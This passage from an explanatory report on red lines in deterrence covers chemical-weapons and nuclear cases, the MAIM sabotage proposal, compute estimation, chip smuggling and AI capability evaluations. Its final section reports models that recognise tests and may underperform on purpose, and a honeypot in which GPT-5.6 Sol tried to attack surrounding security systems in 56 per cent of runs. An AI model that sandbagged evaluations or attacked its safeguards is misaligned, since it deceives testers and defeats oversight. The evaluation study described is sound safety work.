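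The weak point in Bush's explanation is the question of whether Syria had a weapons programme because, as Jeffrey Lewis noted, nobody in the room seemed to see any other purpose for the reactor. US agencies could have remained unsure about the programme for years after the reactor started operating. Olmert asked only whether the building was a reactor, and the evidence showed that it was.

Bush also made no serious effort to stop Israel. He later wrote that Olmert had not asked him for a green light and that he had not given one. If he had thought there was a substantial chance that the building was harmless, he would have had strong reasons to object. His acceptance of the strike suggests that he was worried less about the building's purpose than about whether the United States could publicly justify bombing it. Doubt still contributed to his decision, since an attack without a clear finding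 would have done Washington more harm. It increased the risks of acting at least as much as it affected Bush's own beliefs.

### Why doubt is useful to leaders

A leader who blames incomplete evidence for inaction keeps the threat alive, at least on paper, whereas one who admits that a strike is too dangerous does not. The rival cannot rule out a strike next time if the evidence is better. Allies who want action can still hope for it, and those who oppose it have no reason to object yet.

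A government's claim to be in doubt is also hard for outsiders to challenge. The strongest evidence is often secret, so a journalist or an opposition politician cannot easily show that the government knows more than it admits. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* (2018) argues that attribution problems can make it harder for the public to judge what its government does. This makes it easier for a government to exaggerate its doubts, or to exaggerate its certainty, as happened over Iraq.

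Doubt works best as an excuse for inaction when it is real, because a leader who claimed to be unsure would look foolish if nobody could reasonably question the evidence. Sincere disagreement among experts therefore does not settle whether doubt restrained the government. The scientists who doubted that the 1979 flash over the southern ocean was a nuclear test seem to have been honest, but their doubts were still convenient for President Carter.

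Even the victim of an attack can find doubt useful. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) distinguish uncertainty about who carried out an attack from deniability, which is whether the attacker has left itself room to deny it. They note that Israel stayed silent for more than a decade about its bombing of Al Kibar. Few governments doubted who was responsible, but the silence suited Assad, who said the Israelis had hit an unused military building. Without an Israeli boast or a public dispute about a reactor, he was under less pressure to retaliate.

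### Do voters accept doubt as an excuse?

Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the support a leader loses at home by making a threat and then backing down. If citing new information reduces this loss, leaders have a reason to cite it whether or not it changed their minds.

*Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, tested this in 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited online. Everyone read that a country had invaded its neighbour. Some then read that the president had promised to stay out, and others that he had threatened to send troops if the attack continued. In every version the attack continued, and the president either sent troops or did not. Participants then said whether they approved of how he had handled the situation.

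Among respondents who read that a president had promised to stay out of a conflict and kept his word, 51 per cent approved. When he threatened to send troops and then did nothing, approval was 29 per cent. When he backed down after receiving new information that involvement was not in America's interests, approval was 65 per cent, higher than when he had never made a threat.

Levy and colleagues based the new-information part of their experiment on Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), who used a similar invasion scenario in which the president always stayed out in the end. In the 2012 study, 33 per cent approved of a president who never threatened to intervene and 39 per cent approved of one who made a threat and then backed down citing new information, a difference too small to rule out chance. This suggests that new information can remove the penalty for backing down, but only Levy and colleagues'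 experiment gives good evidence of a reward.

Neither experiment tested doubt about whether a red line had been crossed. Respondents knew that the invasion had happened and who was responsible. The new information was about whether fighting would serve American interests, and it came with the agreement of military experts, which might have been what persuaded people. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the two separately. Each softened the penalty, and new intelligence had a slightly larger effect.

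The experiments probably also make the excuse look more effective than it is in politics. The researchers told respondents as fact that the president had received new information, whereas real voters hear the president claim this while opponents call it an excuse. Obama faced such pressure in 2013, when Senator Feinstein and others urged him to act. The sample was also younger, more male and better educated than the country's population, although the results were similar when the researchers analyzed subgroups separately.

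These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that leaders cite doubt mainly to placate voters. If voters forgive a president who says that a war would not serve the country's interests, he can give that reason openly. Citing doubt instead helps him mainly abroad, because it does not reveal to the rival that the threat is empty.

Another experiment did vary how sure the government was about the culprit. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) showed 2,025 Americans pairs of imagined responses to a cyberattack and asked them to choose one from each pair. Intelligence agencies might be 70 per cent certain that China was responsible in one scenario, and 40 per cent certain that it was Britain in the other. The scenarios also varied the kind of retaliation and the risk of escalation. The researchers compared many such choices to estimate how much each feature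 mattered.

Public support for retaliating against a cyberattack fell as certainty about the attacker fell. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) reports a threshold for support of about 60 per cent certainty, though it depended on the suspect. At 50 per cent, people were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. Treating allies and rivals differently is partly reasonable, since wrongly punishing an ally does more harm. But the percentage should already reflect how likely each country was to attack, so a country's reputation should not count again as evidence of guilt.

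A threshold of 60 per cent is far below the airtight proof that American officials demanded in April 2013, which suggests that voters do not always force leaders to wait for near certainty. But the figure covers economic and diplomatic responses as well as military ones, and people may well want more proof before a bombing than before sanctions. They may also be quicker to avenge an attack on their own country than one on Syrians. Governments rarely give the public a percentage, so voters usually judge from phrases such as "high confidence".

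Delay seems to matter as well. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied the details of an attack and found that uncertain attribution and late discovery both reduced public support for retaliation, while the scale of the damage made little difference. This held for physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. If a long investigation has a similar effect to late discovery, a leader who sincerely waits for proof may have less public support for action by the time it arrives. That leader can then end up doing nothing, just like one who only pretended to have doubts.

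Factors other than doubt about who ordered an attack also protect its sponsor. In a 2026 study, Sukin and Hedgecock asked 735 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, how the United States should respond to an attack in Somalia that killed four American soldiers and eight civilians. They varied whether the attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor, and whether the attack was physical or electronic.

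When the Iranian army was responsible, 27 per cent of the cadets preferred a physical attack on Iran. When Iranian-sponsored insurgents were responsible, only 7 per cent did, although 71 per cent of that group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. Most cadets still wanted a military response, but usually against the insurgents. Several explained that attacking Iran could start a larger war. One wrote that the United States might not be able to prove the connection and would look "in the wrong".

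The cadets were answering a survey and faced no consequences for their choices, but their answers help explain why a deniable crossing of a red line may draw a weak response even when the evidence is good. When an intermediary is involved, the victim can punish someone less dangerous than the sponsor. A government that punishes the intermediary and says it cannot prove the sponsor's role may be giving a true reason, but not its main one.

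### How much doubt explains

The table applies the four tests to the main cases in which the United States held back for at least some time.

| Case | Looked for evidence? | Standard moved? | Acted on proof? | Did others use force? | Role of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, spring 2013 | Yes, with no deadline | Yes, by June | Sent aid, no strike | No | Delayed a finding and perhaps aid |
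| Chlorine in Syria, 2014–16 | Yes, through the UN and OPCW | Unclear | Diplomacy, then sanctions | No | Mostly cover |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | Yes | No | Proof of a weapons programme never came | Israel did | Partial cause |
| Iran, 2022 to June 2025 | Yes | Yes, in 2025 | Attacked without proof of a decision to build a bomb | Israel did | Partial cause |
| Pakistan, 1985–89 | Some officials feared the answer | Probably, in 1990 | Stopped aid in 1990 | No | Mostly cover |

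In Syria, doubt delayed the American finding in the spring of 2013 that the government had used chemical weapons, but that finding did not lead to a strike. Over Iran, doubt about whether its leaders wanted a bomb allowed two presidents to wait, until Trump attacked in June 2025 with that question still in dispute. On Pakistan, American officials relied on the narrowest reading of "possess" while the Afghan war made American aid valuable. After Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush stopped certifying that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device.

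There is no good evidence that doubt alone prevented an attack in any of these cases. Al Kibar comes closest, but Bush had other reasons not to attack. The record is uneven because governments seldom publish what they would have done with better proof. These are also famous cases in which the stakes were high and force was risky, and doubt may more often decide the outcome of less prominent disputes over whether to impose sanctions or expel diplomats.

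Doubt seems to matter more when a response is modest enough for a government to be undecided about it. A few more weeks of uncertainty could delay weapons for Syrian rebels, because Washington was already inclined to help them, but made little difference to a bombing campaign that the Pentagon opposed. Doubt can also restrain a government indirectly by making its allies less willing to support it, as it did to some extent in the British vote after Ghouta.

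## What line would a threat against an AI project draw, and could others see it crossed?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a plan to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The plan is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

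Proponents of threatening AI projects argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten every country that did not have it. A builder that kept control of it could invent weapons that overcame its rivals' defences, perhaps even their nuclear deterrents. If the builder lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was complete, and a government that expected this would have less reason to begin.

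### What MAIM would punish

The paper describes the forbidden conduct as an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" and the targets as "destabilizing AI projects", as opposed to data centres that only run consumer services. It also warns that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". On that wording, the trigger is a rival's belief, and a government cannot be sure what a rival will believe about its project.

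The most specific candidate for a line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which a large population of AIs designs the next generation without human help. Once one AI can do the work of a top researcher, its owner can copy it thousands of times. They calculate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, and they think losing control of a full-speed recursion is highly likely.

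Sabotage would begin quietly and become more violent if the rival did not stop:

- **Espionage** reveals what the rival is building and where.
- **Covert sabotage** includes tampering with training data, stealing or corrupting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and making chips fail more often.
- **Overt cyberattacks** shut down data centres, their cooling or their power plants.
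- **Physical attacks** destroy the buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary.
- **Wider hostilities** threaten assets that have nothing to do with AI.

They want governments to make this sequence known in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war.

Covert sabotage can be mistaken for an ordinary failure, because training runs often disappoint anyway. The paper counts this as an advantage, since it gives an attacker cover. But a government that blames a software bug does not learn that it has crossed a line. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, argues that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace a particular attack. This is plausible as long as governments expect sabotage in general. It fits poorly with the reply's other claim that early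 attacks can show a rival it has gone too far, since the rival would have to notice them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence of this kind, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, attackers could threaten only missile strikes, and the result would be dangerously unstable.

Governments would rely first on spies to detect a forbidden project. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most AI companies. They also hope the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

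No government appears to have publicly declared such a line, though one could have given a warning in private. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend policy. Its remit reportedly includes how Washington should respond to AI incidents (Wasinger and Yang, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, 2026). Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks of AI escaping human control (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026), but preparing for an accident is different from threatening a rival.

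The lack of a declared line casts some doubt on the claim that MAIM already describes how the great powers behave. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. One answer is that governments do not yet believe superintelligence is close enough to fight over.

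### Would a rival notice a recursion?

In the terms Altman uses for weak red lines, Abecassis thinks a line at fully automated AI research would be incomplete, unverifiable and imprecise.

He worries first that a recursion might go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. A government that waits for one has left itself almost no margin. He likens this to a very short breakout time between acceptable use, such as AIs that write software, and a decisive weapon.

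He also expects "salami slicing", in which a country moves towards the forbidden result in steps too small to justify a response. If AIs took over a share s of research work and finished it in almost no time, the whole job would go faster by a factor of 1 / (1 − s), which is 2 when s is 50 per cent, 10 when it is 90 per cent and 20 when it is 95 per cent. A country could therefore get the tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues while humans still did a tenth of the work, and could truthfully deny that its research was fully automated. Scarce chips and slow experiments would reduce the gain in practice. Still, the country would be in a similar position to Iran in 2025, which held uranium enriched to 60 per cent and had done nearly all the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

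Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, has other drawbacks. A model built to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too, so the line would cover ordinary commercial products. Even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will do, and they can improve it considerably after the main training run. A foreign government would have to judge from a distance whether a model had crossed the line, using tests that are hard to interpret even with direct access to the model.

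Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. A government is supposed to win access by threatening to sabotage projects that cross the line, but without access it cannot tell which projects have crossed it. It could instead threaten something else, such as unrelated AI projects or non-AI assets, but that would be blackmail over a much wider range of targets.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with deterrence of a nuclear attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, radar and satellites detect it in time, and the target knows who fired. AI development has no equivalent moment. Developers might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites, and even if they worked in the open, a rival might not know how dangerous the system was. Wildeford and Delaney add that most people regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles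 at a data centre as outrageous, so a government would need to be very sure before it acted.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed advances. He imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Washington sabotages the harmless project, and China retaliates. In the opposite case, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

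Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors. Chips, data centres and computing power are incomplete signs of progress, because better algorithms, designs and use of data also matter. A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working at once. Spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its technology, so looking for evidence could cause the confrontation the evidence was meant to prevent. He also expects a country near the line to publish false information to make itself look further behind than it is.

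### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable line. They define it as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. They say that by most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. If that line proved too late, the inspections that MAIM encourages could support earlier ones.

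They also deny that a threat needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. Laws use words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. But they accept that a threat to act against "AGI", or human-level AI, would be too vague to guide anyone. They expect governments to refine their lines by talking to each other.

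The cyberattack example supports only part of their case. Nobody knows exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response, but everyone would know if the power grid went down. A line at recursion would also be imprecise, and a country with no spies in the laboratory couldn't verify whether it had been crossed. Deliberate vagueness helps a country less when it cannot see the conduct it is threatening to punish.

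Their answer to Arnold is better. They say poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous. Governments would spy on each other and fear surprise even without MAIM, and explicit warnings might reduce the number of mistakes. They also object to the comparison with nuclear retaliation, since MAIM is meant to stop a project early and is closer to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the Iranian case is also a warning, because the dispute was largely about how to interpret a programme that had not yet produced a weapon.

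### How to estimate training compute from outside

A government could instead forbid training runs above a fixed amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Such a limit can at least be stated as a number. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report runs above 10^26 operations, though nobody proposed attacking a company for exceeding that threshold.

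An outsider who cannot see a company's records can estimate the compute of a run as

chips × speed × utilisation × time × share.

Speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second at its peak. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak it achieves in practice, which is less than one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Share is the fraction of a company's chips given to one run. The company also uses chips for experiments and serving customers.

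Suppose satellite photographs and purchase records suggest that a site holds about 100,000 chips, give or take 30,000. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The table gives a reasonable range for each input.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 70,000 | 130,000 | 1.9 |
| Operations per second per chip | 10^15 | 10^15 | 1 |
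| Utilisation | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Time | 60 days | 120 days | 2 |
| Share given to one run | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | **2.7 × 10^25** | **6.1 × 10^26** | **22** |

Each input is off by at most a factor of three, but the errors multiply, so the highest estimate is 22 times the lowest. The estimates range from about a quarter of the limit to six times the limit.

A better chip count would not help much. If a spy reported that the site held exactly 100,000 chips, the estimates would still span a factor of twelve and fall on both sides of the limit. Knowing what share of the chips were working on one run would help more. If the spy also learned that this share was 90 per cent, even the lowest estimate, 1.2 × 10^26, would be clearly over the limit. But photographs can't show the share, because it depends on how the company schedules its work.

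The extremes are unlikely, because all four uncertain inputs would have to be low, or all high, at once. If every value in each range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, the chance that the run passed 10^26 is about 85 per cent, just below the 87.5 per cent that the earlier example required for a strike. A second analyst might accept everything else but believe that no company would give more than half its chips to one run, and would then put the chance at about 60 per cent. Both analysts have made honest assumptions, and a minister who prefers to wait, or to act, can choose the estimate that better supports that preference.

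Even the speed is less certain than the table implies. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and some developers now use 8-bit for much of their training. If the analyst does not know which format a company used, the top of the range doubles again.

A fixed limit also goes out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it grows more than sixfold in two years, so a run that once needed an exceptional cluster becomes routine.

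### What DeepSeek's chips did and did not reveal

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones at what seemed a much lower cost. American policymakers said they had not expected it. Arnold treats the episode as a failure of warning, since the company credited much of its success to better algorithms.

R1 was built on an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At a rental price of $2 an hour, this came to $5.6 million. The figure soon became famous as the cost of the model, although DeepSeek had stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out the price of buying the chips. Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM paper, said on CNBC that month that he understood DeepSeek to have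 about 50,000 H100s.

The two figures do not contradict each other, because one describes a single run and the other a whole company. DeepSeek's account is also internally consistent. A common rule estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The reported chip time would have allowed about 10^25 at peak speed, which implies a normal utilisation of about 33 per cent. Outsiders can check the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but they have to trust the company on the number of tokens and the chip hours.

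If Wang was right about the 50,000 chips, an American analyst in 2025 who knew only that number and the length of the run would have estimated between 1.8 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations, using the table's ranges for utilisation and share. If DeepSeek's report is accurate, even the lower figure is more than five times too high, and the upper one exceeds a limit that was 30 times the real run's total. The error would come from the assumed share of chips used, because 2,048 chips are only about 4 per cent of 50,000.

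Better forensic evidence about DeepSeek's later chips has since appeared. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, examines the weights that Chinese companies release. A developer fills a new model with random values before training it, and faint traces of those values remain afterward. The investigators searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce the traces. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded the H100 generation and which the United States does not allow companies to ship to China. The same companies' earlier models matched older chips. The investigators confirmed the match on real Blackwell hardware for one DeepSeek model and one Moonshot model.

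This is strong evidence about the type of chip that created the starting values. It supports but does not prove the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training, as Unemployment Labs acknowledges. It does not show how many chips were used, and they might have been outside China. The method also requires a published model, and a government building a secret superintelligence would be unlikely to publish one.

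### Smuggled chips

An estimate that starts from a rival's national stock of chips is even less certain. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese buyers have a reason to hide what they own.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

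Epoch AI reached the estimate in two ways. The first adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each seems to sell. The medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but both methods rely partly on press reports and probably count some of the same chips. The main unknown is how much of the smuggling investigators detect. The 300,000 alleged chips imply a total of 375,000 if they have found 80 per cent of it, and 3 million if they have found 10 per cent.

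Other records also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace several routes that restricted Nvidia chips probably take, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

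Nvidia long denied that its chips were being smuggled on a significant scale. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes the company calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules but could not control where its chips went after a sale.

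Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them, according to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but didn't say how many it found in those warehouses. Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". At the hearing he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still investigating after the company had blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies smuggling.

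The 50,000 chips this customer was missing in the first audit were mostly Blackwells, and Epoch AI counts them as equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. If they were all in one place in China, they would make a cluster about the size of the one in the worked example, but if Huang's count is right, they never left Southeast Asia.

Nvidia knows more about its customers than most outsiders do, but its chief executive could not be relied on for definite answers. In an earlier private interview with House committees, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Those answers covered many subjects besides chip counts. But a supplier that could lose sales if it finds smuggling has a reason not to look too hard, much as American officials had a reason not to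 look too hard at Pakistan's bomb.

Even a perfect count of the chips in China would miss some of the computing power available to Chinese companies, because they can rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia over the internet, which is generally legal. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A red line that covered only data centres on Chinese soil would miss the rented chips, and enforcing a broader one could mean sabotaging a data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

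These errors affect estimates of what a rival could do more than judgments about what it has done. A stock of a million chips makes a very large run possible, but smugglers often sell a few hundred at a time, and chips scattered among many owners are hard to use together. To show that a run took place, a government needs evidence about particular sites.

### What satellites and power lines show

Large data centres are hard to hide because they take a long time to build, need heavy power connections and give off a lot of heat through equipment visible from above. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. Epoch AI's public database of large AI data centres relies heavily on satellite photographs and building permits. Intelligence agencies have sharper images and presumably do better.

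Electricity use gives a rough check on the number of chips. An H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts. The 70,000 to 130,000 chips in the worked example would need around 100 to 180 megawatts, as much as a small city. An analyst who knows the capacity of a site's power supply can rule out much larger numbers.

The same reasoning can expose a false destination. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm had reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of them. Grunewald points out that those servers would need over 100 megawatts, while Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred in total. A little-known company is unlikely to have been running them all there.

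Power data can also show that a site is too small to cross the line. A 20-megawatt data centre has room for about 14,000 H100s. If all of them worked on one run for 120 days at 50 per cent utilisation, they would do about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 limit. This conclusion depends on knowing which chips the site uses, because hardware that did twice as much per watt would exceed the limit. It also assumes that the site works alone, and companies may learn to train one model across many sites.

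The evidence is weaker for a large site. A building that draws 150 megawatts could be training one enormous model, running hundreds of experiments or answering questions for millions of customers. Satellite images can show when the building was finished, which sets an earliest date for any run, and roughly how much power it can use, which narrows the range for the first input in the table. They give little evidence of utilisation and almost none of the share.

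Abecassis would therefore draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Others could detect this much more easily than they could detect a recursion, and they would have more time to respond. But the line would forbid buildings that mostly serve ordinary customers, and he accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described the same difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent.

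## Can anyone show that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold?

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a finished AI system can do. A government could instead set a capability threshold, threatening to act once a rival's AI can, for example, break into well-defended networks without help or take over the design of its own successors. The usual way to check whether a system has crossed such a threshold is a capability evaluation, a test meant to show what the system can do.

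Governments have little experience of enforcing such limits against each other. But since 2023 the leading AI companies have set capability thresholds for themselves and promised stronger safeguards, or a pause, if a model crosses them. Their staff can run any test they like on their own models, but they have had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### What a test score is worth

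A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers did not bring out its full ability. Results depend on the wording of the prompt, the software tools the model can use, how long it may run and how many attempts it gets. Even a string of failures leaves some doubt, because a model that succeeds in 22 per cent of its attempts will fail twelve in a row about one time in twenty. That success rate could still be enough for a hacker who can easily retry and needs to succeed only once.

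Recent models also show more signs of recognising tests. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, or follow rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, includes a check for deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a honeypot, a trap that gives a model the chance to misbehave, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Testers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Better training may well explain the improvement, but a model that had spotted the trap would have produced the same result.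 The honeypot tested conduct, but a model could hold back in the same way on a test of ability.

The table shows how much a single test result should change a tester's confidence that a model has the ability. The calculations start from an assumed 50 per cent chance that the model has it, and a 5 per cent chance that a model without it passes the test.

| Chance that a capable model passes | Probability of the ability after a pass | Probability of the ability after a failure |
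|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 60% | 92% | 30% |
| 30% | 86% | 42% |

A failure is reassuring if the testing is good, but it barely changes the odds that the model has crossed the threshold if the testing is poor or the model sometimes holds back. A pass is stronger evidence in every row, but poor testing weakens it too, because a larger share of passes are flukes. In the last row, even a pass would leave the probability just short of the 87.5 per cent that the earlier example required for a strike.

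High scores can also mislead because a model may have seen the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI worried about this when GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. The model scored 39 per cent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the gap can't be attributed to contamination alone. During the same test, however, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised.

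Comparing two models on the same test avoids some of these problems. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, used 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is good evidence of a large improvement, but a threshold depends on an absolute level of ability, and no score out of 226 corresponds to that level.

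### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a more realistic test on 1 December 2026, using a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. In earlier simulations, the institute had left a weak route for models to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it left none this time, so a model had to discover its own way in.

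GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the title refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's best run.

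Twelve successes out of twelve are unlikely to be luck. If the true success rate were below about 78 per cent, the chance of that result would have been less than one in twenty. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

It is harder to tell how well the result would carry over to a real company. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding. A real defender who noticed an attack halfway through a 15-hour run could have cut it off. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer weak points to exploit. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they were effectively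 like an intruder who already had a foothold. The next version will test attacks from outside and from a foothold separately.

These limits all concern whether the test was too easy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports the institute's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, and the two Astra models can probably do more than this network required.

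### Is that "Critical"?

The institute says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model can reach that level in two ways. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks, without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

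Zero Energy is relevant to the second definition, but OpenAI had decided on the rating three months earlier, based on other evidence. Its experts had tested GPT-6 Astra against a hardened browser, where it broke out of the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. Someone disputing the rating could argue that a network without defenders is not a hardened target, and that an attack that starts from a foothold does not run from beginning to end. These objections are reasonable, but they apply only to the Zero Energy test.

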